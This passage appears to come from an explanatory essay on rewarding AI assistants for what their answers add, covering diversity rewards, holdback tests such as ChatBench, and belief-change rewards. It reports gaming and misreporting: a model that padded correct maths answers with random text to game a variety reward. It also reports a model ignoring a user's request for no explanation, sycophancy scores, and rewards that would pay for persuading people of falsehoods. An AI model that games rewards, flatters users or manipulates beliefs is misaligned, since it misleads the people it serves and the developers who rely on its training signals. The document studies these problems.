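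The shopping task suits the method unusually well because the requirement is clear and the outcome is known at once, whereas career advice may take ten years to judge. People also see only the result of the choice they made. In the study, anyone who bought nothing got no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly said no television had 8K resolution would have caused no regret. The training also had little effect on sycophancy in a separate test, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained on later ratings 0.667.

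### Rewarding a set of answers

None of these rewards stops an assistant from giving the same good joke every time. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, have the model write several answers to each prompt and give each one

quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

A reward model scores quality, and a classifier decides whether two answers have essentially the same meaning. In one example, two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two-thirds of its quality score, while the two original jokes keep their full scores. A bug joke with a quality of 0.9 therefore gets a reward of 0.6, which is now lower than that of an original joke at 0.7 but still higher than that of an unfunny original joke at 0.2.

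This works against the raters' preference for typical text, and in Li and colleagues' tests it didn't reduce quality. GPT-4o judged the answers on a standard benchmark, and a separate test counted distinct answers to the same request:

| Model and training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Trained for quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Trained for quality × difference | 55.2% | 5.49 |
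| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Trained for quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Trained for quality × difference | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Li and colleagues think quality rose because the model explored more kinds of answer during training. But judges and users may not want the same things. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and no explanation, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The trained model named three different shops in four attempts, but it explained each choice at length despite the user's request.

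Models can exploit a reward for variety. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on school mathematics with one reward for correct final answers and another for variety. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which made its answers look different from one another. Weighting variety by how closely each answer resembled the question didn't help, because the model added irrelevant text on related subjects. The model stopped padding its answers when a reward model scored the entire answer.

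*Forty Shades of Blue* rewards an answer for being different only if its quality reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. It also penalizes excessive length and switching language. The training ties variety to a numbered role in the instructions, such as "You are role 3". With roles, the model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, compared with about 18 for the original. Without a role, it behaves normally, which is useful for questions with one correct answer, such as Einstein's date of birth.

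All these methods measure how an answer differs from other answers the model might give, without considering what the user already knows. If the user has heard every joke about bugs, a set with one bug joke and three on other subjects is better than four bug jokes, but the reward doesn't depend on what this user has heard.

### A holdback test for answers

The most direct way to measure what an answer adds is to withhold it from some people, as Spotify does with recommendations. Researchers give everyone the same question or decision, let a random half use the assistant, and compare the two groups' results.

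Rewarding what an answer adds can rank assistants differently from testing the assistants alone. Suppose half of people's questions are easy and half are hard, and people trust their own answers to the easy ones and follow the assistant on the hard ones.

| Share correct | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Assistant X alone | 99% | 60% | 79.5% |
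| Assistant Y alone | 80% | 75% | 77.5% |
| People with X | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| People with Y | 95% | 75% | 85% |

X scores higher than Y by itself, but it raises people's accuracy by only 10 points, while Y raises it by 17.5. Much of X's advantage is on questions people could already answer.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, ran this kind of test with 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Some participants answered each question themselves before consulting an assistant, which shows how the same person's answers changed. Others used the assistant from the start, because answering first might alter how people use it.

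GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B when the models answered alone. When people used them, the gap was 9 points for those who went straight to the assistant and 5 for those who first answered on their own. A model's accuracy on a question correlated only weakly (0.26 or 0.27) with how much it improved people's answers to that question, partly because there were few human answers per question. People also left out details that the models received when tested alone, and sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes.

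Studies of this kind have reached very different results:

- Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. They conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with the chatbots in the study, which included GPT-4o.
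- In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.
- *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, compared with ordinary internet access. On one long-form test, the two groups did about equally well.

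The medical students may have been better than members of the public at describing a case and judging the reply. The results also depend on what the comparison group can use, since an answer adds less for someone with a good search engine than for someone with nothing. Newer models might do better than those in Bean and colleagues' study, but their exam scores alone wouldn't show it.

How much an answer appears to help also depends on when the help is measured. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who had no language model, unrestricted access to one, or a version that guided them. During practice, the guided group did no better than the others. On a later quiz without help, it scored 23 points higher than the group with no model (95% confidence interval 5 to 39) and 16 points higher than the group with unrestricted access, though chance could explain the second gap. The classes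 were small and the analysis was exploratory, but the result shows why a test has to specify whether an answer should help someone finish the current exercise or do the next one alone.

A holdback test is too slow to score every answer during training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 80%, researchers need about 290 people in each group. But developers could run such tests on a sample of questions to check whether the reward reflects what an answer adds. If it does, answers with higher rewards should produce larger gains.

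### When the user is already right

A user who is already right is a hard case for all of these methods, because agreeing is correct but may add nothing. An example is when the yeast is dead and the baker is already 95% sure of it.

| Method | What happens when the baker is right |
|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | It doesn't apply, provided the detector recognises that the baker is right |
| Fall in the assistant's uncertainty | It can reward more questions when the baker only needs a quick yes |
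| Judgement after the outcome | Good bread earns the same credit whether or not the answer helped |
| Quality × difference | It can favour a wrong answer because the right one is common |
| Holdback test | Bare agreement scores close to zero and useful extra advice scores more |

The case in the fourth row can happen even with a fairly good reward model. Suppose three of four drafts correctly give the yeast as the cause and have a quality score of 0.9, while the fourth gives the cold as the cause, plausibly enough to score 0.5. Each correct draft differs from only one of the other three, so its score falls to 0.3. The wrong draft differs from all three, so it keeps its 0.5. Multiplying quality by difference keeps false answers from outscoring correct ones only if the false answers have a quality close to zero.

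Paying for surprise would be worse. One could reward an answer by how far it moves the baker's belief, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or by how much it reduces the baker's uncertainty. Neither depends on whether the new belief is true:

| Belief that it's the yeast (true) | Size of the change, in bits | Fall in uncertainty, in bits | Gain in belief in the truth, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
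| Rises from 95% to 99% | 0.04 | 0.21 | +0.06 |
| Falls from 95% to 50% | 1.20 | −0.71 | −0.93 |
| Falls from 95% to 1% | 4.20 | 0.21 | −6.57 |

An assistant paid for the size of the change would earn about 100 times as much for convincing the baker of a falsehood as for confirming the truth. One paid for reducing uncertainty would earn the same for both. The last column avoids the problem by using

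log₂(new belief in the true answer) − log₂(old belief in the true answer)

which is positive only if the person ends up closer to the truth. It gives a small reward for confirming what the baker was nearly sure of, and a large one for correcting someone who was confidently wrong.

This danger is practical because assistants can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models instructed to persuade British adults of a chosen political position succeeded, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model. A reward for changing beliefs would reinforce such persuasion whether or not the position was right. It would also add to the incentive to exaggerate that Cheng and Reshidi describe.

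Novelty is safer when something else decides whether an answer is correct. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, estimate the value of each document that a model retrieves as

ρ · novelty + (1 − ρ) · effectiveness

where ρ is between 0 and 1. This estimate guides the model during training on when to stop searching and how much to read, but the main reward comes from getting the final answer right. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 9.4 points higher than with an earlier method over seven sets of questions. As a reward for answers to people, the sum alone would be risky, because enough novelty can make up for a complete lack of effectiveness.

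Scoring truth separately is possible for arithmetic and many facts, but much harder for advice about a quarrel, where raters may disagree about what is true. Even for facts, the developer has to estimate what the user knows. In the earlier example of two bakers, the yeast answer was worth 5 to the baker who didn't know about yeast and nothing to the one who did, while the cold kitchen answer was worth 3 to both. If q is the probability that a baker knows about yeast, the yeast answer is worth 5 · (1 − q) on average. The assistant should choose it if q is below 40% and give the cold kitchen answer otherwise.

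The simplest way to estimate q is to ask people what they think before they see the answer, as Chang and colleagues did. But an assistant that sees the user's guess may repeat it, and stored profiles also made models more likely to agree inappropriately. Developers can avoid this in training by showing the guess to whatever calculates the reward but not to the assistant. In ordinary use, the assistant needs some information about what the user knows to choose what to add, so it also has to learn to treat a user's belief as a sign of what they have already heard, not as evidence that the belief is true.
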